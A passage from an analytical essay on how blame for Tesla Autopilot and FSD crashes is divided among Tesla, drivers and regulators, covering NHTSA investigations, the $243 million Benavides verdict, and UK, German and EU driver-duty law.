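By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. NHTSA sorted the 467 into three types:

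- In 211, the Tesla hit something ahead when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.
- In 145, it left the road on a wet or otherwise slippery surface.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had cancelled Autosteer by accident.

In the third type, the driver turns the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but cruise control stays on. The driver may believe the car is still steering. If so, nobody is steering, which is the control deficit that Flemisch and colleagues warned about.

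NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with high "control authority", meaning that the system takes on much of the driving. Authority in this sense is closer to strength of influence than to permission. Strong steering and easy activation made drivers more confident in the system, and the checks were too weak to correct this. The resulting "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

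Some of the evidence is less complete than the total of 467 suggests. *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be* reports that NHTSA's engineers closely examined 109 of the frontal crashes, and that in at least half of them the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. In the rest of the 109, the driver may have had less time. The article also reports that NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because its system lacked basic precautions that competitors had.

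### Did the recall work?

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, while NHTSA was still investigating. It did not agree with the agency's analysis, according to Digital Dealer, and Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* calls the recall voluntary. The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

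- Drivers could choose to activate Autopilot with a single pull of the control. With this setting, overriding the steering by accident also switches off cruise control, so the car slows down and the driver is more likely to notice.
- The car checked the driver's attention more strictly when approaching traffic lights or signs off the highway.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
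- It suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings.
- On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

More than 98% of the cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But soon after the update's release, NHTSA found 20 crashes involving updated cars, and these fell into the same three types. In April 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

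| Type of crash | Original investigation | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Hit something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Left a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Left the road after the driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions are almost identical, so there is no sign that the update solved one problem but not the others. But 20 crashes is a small sample, and the proportions would also stay the same if the update reduced all three types equally. To find out whether crashes became rarer, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with and without the update, and it asked Tesla for weekly figures.

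The regulator also had evidence about the design. When testers covered the cabin camera, the warnings started no sooner than they had before the update. The single-pull setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it on or off while driving. Tesla had also released updates to reduce two kinds of crash without including them in the recall. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

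*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026) includes a timeline up to October 2026 that lists the opening of this inquiry but no result.

### The investigations of FSD

In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate crashes in glare, fog and dust involving FSD, Tesla's more capable system. In March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla had been developing a better detection system, and estimated that it might have affected three of the nine crashes.

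In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits, or that it was up to them to intervene. A better warning could tell drivers that the system has reached its limits. But if they didn't know they had to intervene, they had misunderstood their own role, and a warning about fog might not be enough to correct that.

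In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into cars that allegedly broke traffic laws with FSD on. It had linked 58 incidents to the system by then, according to Electrek (2026). The agency is examining whether the car can respond correctly to traffic signals, signs and lane markings, so it is looking first at the machine's ability, not the driver's.

Some inquiries have ended in Tesla's favor. NHTSA closed one into unexpected braking in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated danger to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). In April it had closed another into a feature for moving a parked car by phone. That feature had caused only minor damage, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

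Crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but nobody had independently confirmed that it was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in partly redacted federal filings. A report that Autopilot or FSD was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

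Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD the same month. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the cabin camera will work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, previously a known weakness, and monitoring will be less strict in the driving profiles that use higher speeds. Drivers have less time to take over at higher speeds, so this change loosens monitoring when their ability to take over matters more.

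### What the name promises

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. An administrative law judge agreed in December 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and in February 2026 it announced that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

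The judge's decision concerned advertising and did not establish that the name had caused any crash. But it is relevant to the gap that NHTSA described, because a driver who takes the name literally will expect more from the car than it can do. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added to the confusion in December 2025 when he was asked whether drivers could text while using FSD and said it depended on the surrounding traffic. Texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every US state.

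Tesla has kept the FSD name in the United States. In Europe, where Germany's transport ministry had called the name misleading, the company sells the system as Tesla Assisted Driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

### Tesla's defence

Tesla's main reply is that its manuals and on-screen warnings require drivers to stay attentive. The NTSB accepted that the Williston driver had used Autopilot in ways that went against them. The warnings clearly assign drivers this duty, but they don't show whether drivers can stay attentive over time.

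Tesla also argues that its systems make driving safer overall. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports the company's October 2026 figures, which show about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD on. That is about nine times the figure for the average US driver, about 660,000 miles. It is about three times the figure for similar cars, since Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on went about 2 million miles per major collision.

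Nobody has independently audited these numbers, and they depend on what Tesla counts. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds before impact. This includes crashes in which the system switched off at the last moment, but excludes those in which a driver takes over seven seconds before impact and fails to recover from a situation that FSD created. When NHTSA requested data, it asked for crashes in which FSD was on within 15 seconds of impact or Autopilot was on within 30.

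NHTSA also thinks Tesla may have under-reported crashes in the poor-visibility investigation, because the company said limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of late crash reports, some of which had arrived months after the crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If the company's safety figures draw on the same records, they could have the same gaps.

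Crash rates also depend on where people use the system. Suppose there is one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million on other roads, whether FSD or a person is driving. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways and 80% of manual miles are on other roads, FSD will average 2.5 million miles per crash and manual driving about 1.2 million. FSD will look about twice as safe even though it has prevented no crashes.

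Even perfect figures would describe the car and the driver together. When a driver stops FSD from hitting something, the miles still count in FSD's favour. The figures are a fair way to judge whether supervised cars are safe on average, but they don't show what the car can do alone or whether drivers could have prevented the crashes that did happen.

### Ability, authority or fault?

None of these investigations found that drivers lacked the authority to intervene. Drivers could brake or steer at any time, and the accidental cancellations happened partly because overriding was so easy. The findings about authority concern the car, whose software was permitted to steer at Delray Beach and on slippery roads, in conditions that Tesla had not designed it for or had advised drivers to avoid. Under the consistency rule, Tesla should have withdrawn that permission or improved the car. In the recall,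 Tesla did neither for driving off the highway. It let drivers keep using Autopilot there and monitored them more closely, responding to a problem with the car's authority by demanding more of the driver.

The accidental cancellations and the poor-visibility crashes raise questions about the driver's ability, because drivers may not have known that the car had stopped steering or could no longer detect what was ahead. Tesla could reply that Level 2 drivers have to watch the road regardless and can see fog for themselves. That objection is reasonable when the hazard is plainly visible, but weaker when glare also hides the vehicle ahead from the driver, or when the driver is waiting for the car to respond because it has handled many similar situations.

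The 211 frontal crashes are the hardest to classify. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to respond. These drivers had the ability to respond but failed to use it if ability means what a driver could do while paying attention, but many may have lacked it if ability means what people manage to do with a system that seems to need no help. The term "foreseeable misuse" fits both definitions, since it implies that the driver is at fault for the misuse and the designer for not preventing it.

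NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers supports the second reading. Drivers of other Level 2 cars have the same limits, so if Tesla's design encouraged more misplaced confidence than other designs did, at least some of the inattention came from the design. Crash rates per mile for comparable systems on comparable roads would be stronger evidence, because a design that experts judge to be worse may not cause more crashes.

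The Mountain View driver is easier to fault for playing a phone game, because he knew that the car had trouble at that spot. The Fairfield driver is also easier to fault, if the account of falling asleep is true, since people can usually tell when they are too tired to drive. Even so, a car that depends on supervision should slow down long before a sleeping driver reaches a line of cones.

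## How have courts divided blame between Tesla and its drivers?

A civil jury decides who pays for a particular crash, while a safety agency looks for defects and causes. In many US states, jurors use comparative fault, which means they divide the blame by percentage and each party pays that share of the loss. If the loss is $1 million and the jurors put 80% of the fault on a driver and 20% on a carmaker, the carmaker pays $200,000. These are compensatory damages, which make up for the harm. Jurors can add punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct and deter others.

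### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S early in 2019, thinking it would help on his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April he was a few miles from home with Autopilot on, driving on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with little lighting. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

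The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, survived with serious injuries.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom set out many facts that count against McGee in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He accepted that if he had been watching the road, he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He also said he had known that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that noticing a stop sign was his job.

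Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off, with a visual alert, 1.65 seconds before impact, when the Tahoe was about 150 feet away. Tesla's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road.

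Tesla also had a record of how McGee drove. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. The plaintiffs said Tesla neither gave him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the system.

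The plaintiffs said McGee had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, but Tesla disputed this. According to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a trial summary by the legal news service Law360, McGee told the jury that he had been "potentially too comfortable" with Autopilot.

### What the jury had to decide

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial in Miami. The case rested on strict liability, under which a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The plaintiffs still had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect had contributed to the crash.

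According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car lacked camera-based monitoring of the driver, automatic braking for hazards outside its lane, and geofencing, which would have confined Autopilot to suitable roads. They also said Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

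Florida courts use two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under both, courts judge a product by the technology available when the company made it.

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. Its accident expert told jurors that McGee had overridden Autopilot and been in control for the last 75 seconds. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no other car in existence would have stopped while its driver was telling it to go. It also said that the plaintiffs' experts had never identified a comparable 2019 car with all three features they wanted, a claim that would hold even if some cars had two of them.

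The plaintiffs' experts had trouble proving what would have happened without Autopilot. Alan Moore conceded that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and hit the Tahoe in a car without Autopilot. He also accepted that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, thought McGee had reached for the phone because he trusted the car to make up for his inattention. But she had no study showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

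Cummings made a stronger argument about the strikeouts. She said that the remedy in Tesla's 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because its suspensions would probably have locked McGee out of Autopilot that day. This argument relies on the car's record of his behaviour rather than on what he believed, but it assumes that he would have watched the road more closely if he had been steering.

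Jurors also heard that data from the car had been deleted or moved. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it, and Cummings said it showed what the car had detected before the crash. Tesla says Bloom rejected the claim of bad faith before the trial. In October 2025, after the verdict, she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations over the data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

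### From $129 million to $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jurors assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. They valued the harm at $129 million ($70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents) and awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. According to Law360, the verdict was the first to find Autopilot defective.

| Award | Jury's figure | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
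|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59.00 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70.00 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129.00 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200.00 million | none | $200.00 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.57 million |

Early headlines put the verdict at $329 million, the punitive damages plus the plaintiffs' whole loss. Bloomberg Law's corrected report, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025), gives the smaller figure, which excludes McGee's $86 million share because the plaintiffs can't collect it from Tesla. McGee had already settled, so the verdict did not change what he owed them.

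McGee's share of the fault therefore cut Tesla's compensatory damages by two-thirds but did not reduce the punitive damages, which make up 82% of what Tesla owes. In a podcast interview after the trial, Cummings said she thought the jurors had awarded punitive damages because of the missing data. If she is right, most of the money was punishment for how Tesla behaved after the crash. But she had testified for the plaintiffs and was guessing at the jurors' reasons.

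### The judge's rulings and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages, and she refused in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

According to a news article critical of the decision in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge thought that McGee, the driver, might not have known how little he should trust Autopilot and might have had trouble reading the warnings in the manual, which she thought were more like instructions. Tesla has a reasonable reply, since the manual told drivers never to depend on Autosteer to choose a path and warned that ignoring its instructions could cause death.

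The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla still mainly argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. The plaintiffs' answer, reported in September in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), is that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's defects led to the crash and that McGee had been misled about its safety. On 9 November, with the appeal still undecided, Curley (2026) reported that Tesla had again urged the court in a filing to throw out the verdict.

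Business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed briefs supporting Tesla, arguing that large awards deter companies from developing safety technology. A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers filed on the other side, arguing that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026). Both effects are plausible, and this one verdict can't show which is larger.

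The Chamber's brief argues more specifically that a car braking for objects outside its lane would also brake needlessly more often, the risk that Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledged. But this argument applies to only one of the three features. A geofence causes no sudden braking, though it does keep drivers from using the system on some roads where it might have helped them.

### Does the driver's share protect Tesla from punishment?

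The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages. It notes that Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and that the state's courts compare the degree of negligence required to that needed for manslaughter. Because strict liability requires no wrongdoing, the Foundation warns that jurors may punish a company merely for selling a defective product. It argues that any one of three facts rules out punitive damages here: Tesla complied with industry standards, it took steps to reduce misuse, and someone else was mainly at fault.

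Tesla's argument from industry standards is weaker if it rests on SAE International's scale of driving automation, because that scale doesn't set a minimum for how well a car must monitor its driver. Tesla's steps to reduce misuse are better evidence for the company, though the plaintiffs can point out that McGee was able to clear a strikeout by shifting into Park.

The third argument fails because the percentages don't show whether Tesla's conduct deserved punishment. The shares must add up to 100%, so Tesla's 33% shows only that the jurors thought McGee was more at fault. If he was extremely reckless, a company that had also behaved very badly could still end up with a third.

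Tesla also relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a suit over the Delray Beach crash, in which a Florida appeals court ruled out punitive damages. A federal court applying Florida law is supposed to reach the same result on essentially the same facts, and Tesla calls the two records materially identical. But the Delray Beach driver had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, while McGee's car had recorded months of inattention. The Delray Beach crash also killed the driver himself, whereas the people McGee hit had never agreed to share the road with a driver on Autopilot.

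If the court allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Tesla and the three attorneys general say Florida law caps them at three times the compensatory damages that Tesla itself owes. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits them to no more than those compensatory damages. Separately, Tesla wants the jury's valuation of the loss cut from $129 million to $69 million. The table shows what it would pay in each case.

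| Outcome of the appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200.0 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| The same, with the loss valued at $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
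| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | none | $42.6 million |

The cap lowers the award only if the court calculates it from Tesla's share of the damages. Three times the whole $129 million would be $387 million, far more than the jury awarded. Under Tesla's reading, the driver's fault reduces punitive damages as well as compensation. If the jurors had split the fault equally, the cap would have been $193.5 million instead of $127.7 million.

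Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial. Tesla would pay less than that only in the cases in the last two rows, or if the court overturned the verdict on liability.

### Trials Tesla won and cases it settled

Tesla had won earlier trials in California. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by a driver whose Model S had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. One juror told reporters that Tesla had never claimed the car drove itself. In October 2023 a Riverside County jury considered a crash in which a Model 3 had left a highway and hit a tree, killing its driver. The passengers said that Autopilot had malfunctioned, and Tesla disputed that it had been on. Nine of the twelve jurors found no manufacturing defect, which was enough for a verdict.

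Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* attributes Tesla's win in the Riverside case to the driver's drinking. It also notes that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim from outside the Tesla. That difference affects damages as well as the jury's sympathy. When drivers sue, their own fault reduces what they can recover, and in some states they get nothing if they bear more than half of it. McGee's 67% share of the fault would have cost him most or all of any award. The people he hit had done nothing to cause the crash, so his fault reduced only what Tesla owed them.

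The Riverside and Miami juries also considered different claims. The Riverside plaintiffs said that the car had steered off the road by itself, while the Miami plaintiffs said that Autopilot had made a careless driver more careless and had then failed to stop him. A jury could consistently accept the second claim and reject the first.

Tesla has settled other cases. In April 2024, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, the driver in the Mountain View crash, just before a trial in which a jury would have had to weigh his inattention against the car's steering error. The terms are not public. In September 2025, a few weeks after the Miami verdict, Tesla settled with the family of a 15-year-old boy who died in a 2019 crash in California.

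The few verdicts are a poor guide to how juries generally treat Tesla, because the company can settle the cases it expects to lose and take the stronger ones to trial. Its early wins may therefore overstate how often juries would side with it. *Benavides* could be unusual in the opposite way, because Tesla had to explain its missing data. Personal injury lawyers told Law360 that the verdict would encourage others to take similar claims to trial. More verdicts would give a better picture, though carmakers may also respond by settling more often.

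### A driver in criminal court

In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The case was widely reported as the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a partial automation system like Autopilot. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation.

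A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed the offence and does not divide fault between the driver and the carmaker. A defective design can still matter to the defence, since lawyers can argue that a driver who trusted the car was less reckless than one who ignored an obvious danger. Because Riad pleaded no contest, no jury assessed that argument, and his conviction did not require anyone to decide whether Tesla was also to blame.

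### What a percentage of fault measures

A percentage of fault compares the parties on the jury's list and doesn't measure how much of the crash each of them physically caused. In *Benavides*, the jurors were comparing a driver's carelessness with a defect in a product. The two have no common scale, so the jurors had to use their own judgement.

The percentage also doesn't show what the driver was able to do. Suppose one juror thinks McGee could easily have kept his eyes on the road and chose not to. Another thinks three months of smooth driving had lulled him, but holds him to his duty because he knew the car could miss a stop sign. Both might settle on 67%. If the first juror is right, McGee was able to fulfil his duty, but if the second is right, the duty may have exceeded his ability. In that case, under the consistency rule, the problem would lie in giving him that duty.

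For this reason, the verdict neither confirms nor refutes the rule. McGee plainly had the authority to brake, and he had about 11 seconds in which an attentive driver would have seen the junction. It is harder to judge whether he was still able to supervise the car as Tesla required, because his 23 strikeouts may show either that he knew the rules and kept breaking them or that he was unable to supervise the car.

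The result fits the condition Flemisch and colleagues attached to the rule, that whoever had more control should bear more of the responsibility. McGee had set the speed and could have taken over the steering at any moment, and he received the larger share of the blame. But the jurors never had to measure control, and a 60–40 or 90–10 split would have fitted the condition just as well.

Both sides at the trial accepted that the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for what it does, so the jurors also had no reason to ask whether it was sensible to give people that duty. They could hold Tesla responsible for a design that made the duty harder to fulfil, but they couldn't change the duty for future drivers.

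## Can law move responsibility to whoever has control?

Legislators can change the duty that the jurors in *Benavides* had to accept. Britain has passed a law that removes that duty while a car drives itself, and German law reduces it to staying ready to take over. The EU's AI Act leaves people with a duty to oversee AI systems, but requires the organisations that use those systems to equip those people for the task.

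### Britain removes the duty

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who sits where they could control a car but is not controlling it because a government-authorised self-driving feature is on. The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, so prosecutors cannot charge them if it runs a red light.

The protection covers signals and lights as well as steering and braking, but not the person's own condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can still be prosecuted. The Act also removes the protection in four situations:

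- The user gets out and leaves the car parked illegally.
- The car enters a road without someone paying the toll or charge.
- The user tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it is not authorised, or knows that someone else has.
- The car has properly asked the user to take over, and the time allowed has run out.

The last exception is limited. An authorised car has to cope safely if nobody takes over, and if its failure to do so leads to the offence, the user keeps the protection. A person who sleeps through the request may therefore still be safe from prosecution for how the car drives afterwards.

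Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the car up to this standard. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend its authorisation.

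This follows the consistency rule closely. The government checks the machine's ability before giving it authority, and only then takes the duty away from the human. But the company does not face the careless driving charge that the user avoids. It answers to a regulator, which can investigate it and take its cars off the road.

Users who rely on the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the time for taking over had not run out. Much of the evidence will be in the car's data. The Act lets the government require companies to share data with public authorities and with businesses such as insurers, but does not mention accused drivers.

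As of 31 May 2026, Part 1 was marked as not in force in the official text. The government cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. Without an authorised car there can be no user-in-charge, so the protection covered no one at that date.

### Germany narrows the duty

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, has allowed drivers using Level 3 systems to turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, provided they stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the system asks, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver.

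In its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the German government explained that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts have to judge case by case. Looking away while using only an assistance system, such as Level 2, can still count as negligence.

The law also requires the car's system to be able to obey traffic rules, recognise when the driver needs to take over, and alert them early enough. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these conditions.

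The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), a bill that parliament has since passed, replaces the term "highly or fully automated" with "automated" but leaves the driver's duties unchanged. According to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026), it was due to take effect on 1 July 2026.

### The EU supplies what the duty needs

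The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it.

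Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems at work, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Competence and training are parts of ability, so this requirement is close to a legal version of the consistency rule.

If a manager signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations, the right to reject them is not enough to satisfy Article 26(2). The manager must also be trained to judge them. But the article does not limit how many recommendations one person may handle in an hour, and a trained manager with 30 seconds for each can hardly judge them better than an untrained one. The article also doesn't reduce the manager's own responsibility if the employer provides no training. The employer has then broken the law, but the manager may still be blamed at work for a bad decision.

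The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Articles 14 and 26 will do little for motorists. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) notes in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that the AI Act classes self-driving systems as high-risk. However, Article 2(2) exempts vehicles covered by the EU's own approval rules from most of the Act, including both articles. The EU must take Article 14 into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so its requirements may reach cars that way. Article 26(2) would not help private drivers in any case, because someone driving for personal reasons is not a deployer and has no employer to provide the training.

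### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose the motorway driver is reading email when the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals the stationary truck. The table shows the driver's position under each set of rules in three versions of the crash.

| What happens | UK, authorised self-driving car | Germany, Level 3 car | Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car neither warns the driver nor brakes | Protected from prosecution | Allowed to look away, so probably not at fault | Broke the duty to watch the road |
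| The car asks the driver to take over, nobody responds, and it hits the truck after the time runs out | Still protected if the crash happened because the car failed to cope safely | Broke the duty to take over without delay | Broke the duty to watch the road |
| The driver takes over and hits the truck moments later | Protected if the car's actions led to the crash and the driver then drove as a careful and competent driver would | Depends on whether the driver hesitated culpably | Broke the duty to watch the road |

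The British and German rules differ mainly in the second row. In Germany, a driver who ignores the request is at fault even if the car should also have stopped, whereas in Britain the driver can remain protected if the car failed to stop.

These answers concern the driver's fault, but compensation does not always depend on fault. In Germany the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage the car causes even if nobody was careless, and a technical defect is normally no excuse. A driver who is also the keeper can therefore be liable without being at fault. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but drivers can rebut this by showing that they took proper care. The car must record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over, which helps to settle whether the driver was at fault.

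Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, such recovery claims often fail because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the car's data. If so, the keeper's insurer bears the cost and passes it on to motorists through their premiums. There can't have been many such claims, though, because so few Level 3 cars are on the road.

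A new EU directive on defective products should help. It explicitly covers software and makes it easier for victims to prove a defect when a system is very complex. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 already requires insurers to compensate victims of crashes involving automated vehicles. Victims of a crash caused by a Level 2 driver would claim against the driver in the usual way, and could recover damages from the manufacturer only by proving that the car was defective, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides*.

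### Getting the duty back too soon

A request to take over returns the duty to a driver who may not be ready for it. In simulator studies described in the German government's evaluation, drivers sat through long, monotonous Level 3 trips with nothing else to do. Just under half became tired after about half an hour, and about a quarter became very tired or briefly fell asleep. After a request, tired drivers braked too hard, steered less well and crashed more often than alert ones. Reading or watching a film might keep drivers awake, but they would know less about the traffic.

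German law deals with this partly through the word "culpable". A driver who reacts as fast as they can has not hesitated culpably, even if the reaction is slow. But a court could find that a driver who had dozed off had already breached the duty to stay alert enough to respond. People can't always tell when they are about to fall asleep, so this duty may exceed their ability.

The duty to respond to obvious circumstances is also hard to reconcile with permission to look away. If fog makes the system unsuitable and the car doesn't detect it, a driver watching a film might not notice either. The driver would then have to argue in court about how obvious the fog was to someone legally allowed to look away from the road.

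The British rules return the duty later, at the end of the handover period. That period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. The government only has to ensure this as far as it considers reasonably practicable.

Neither law specifies how many seconds' notice a driver must get before taking over. vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a statement by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, objected that the draft German law did not define a timely request. A fixed number would be clearer but not necessarily fairer, since ten seconds may be enough for a driver glancing at a map but not for one who is asleep. HAVEit's interlocked transfers avoided the problem by waiting for signs that the driver had taken over. The UN rules for Level 3 cars require a safe stop if the driver does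 not respond.

The British rules may also discourage drivers from helping. A user-in-charge who does nothing before any request to take over is clearly protected. But one who sees the truck and grabs the wheel becomes the driver, and is protected only if the car's actions led to the crash and the driver's response was careful and competent. Few people would think about this in the second before a crash, but a cautious lawyer might well advise a client not to touch the wheel.

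### Keeping the duty on the driver by choosing the label

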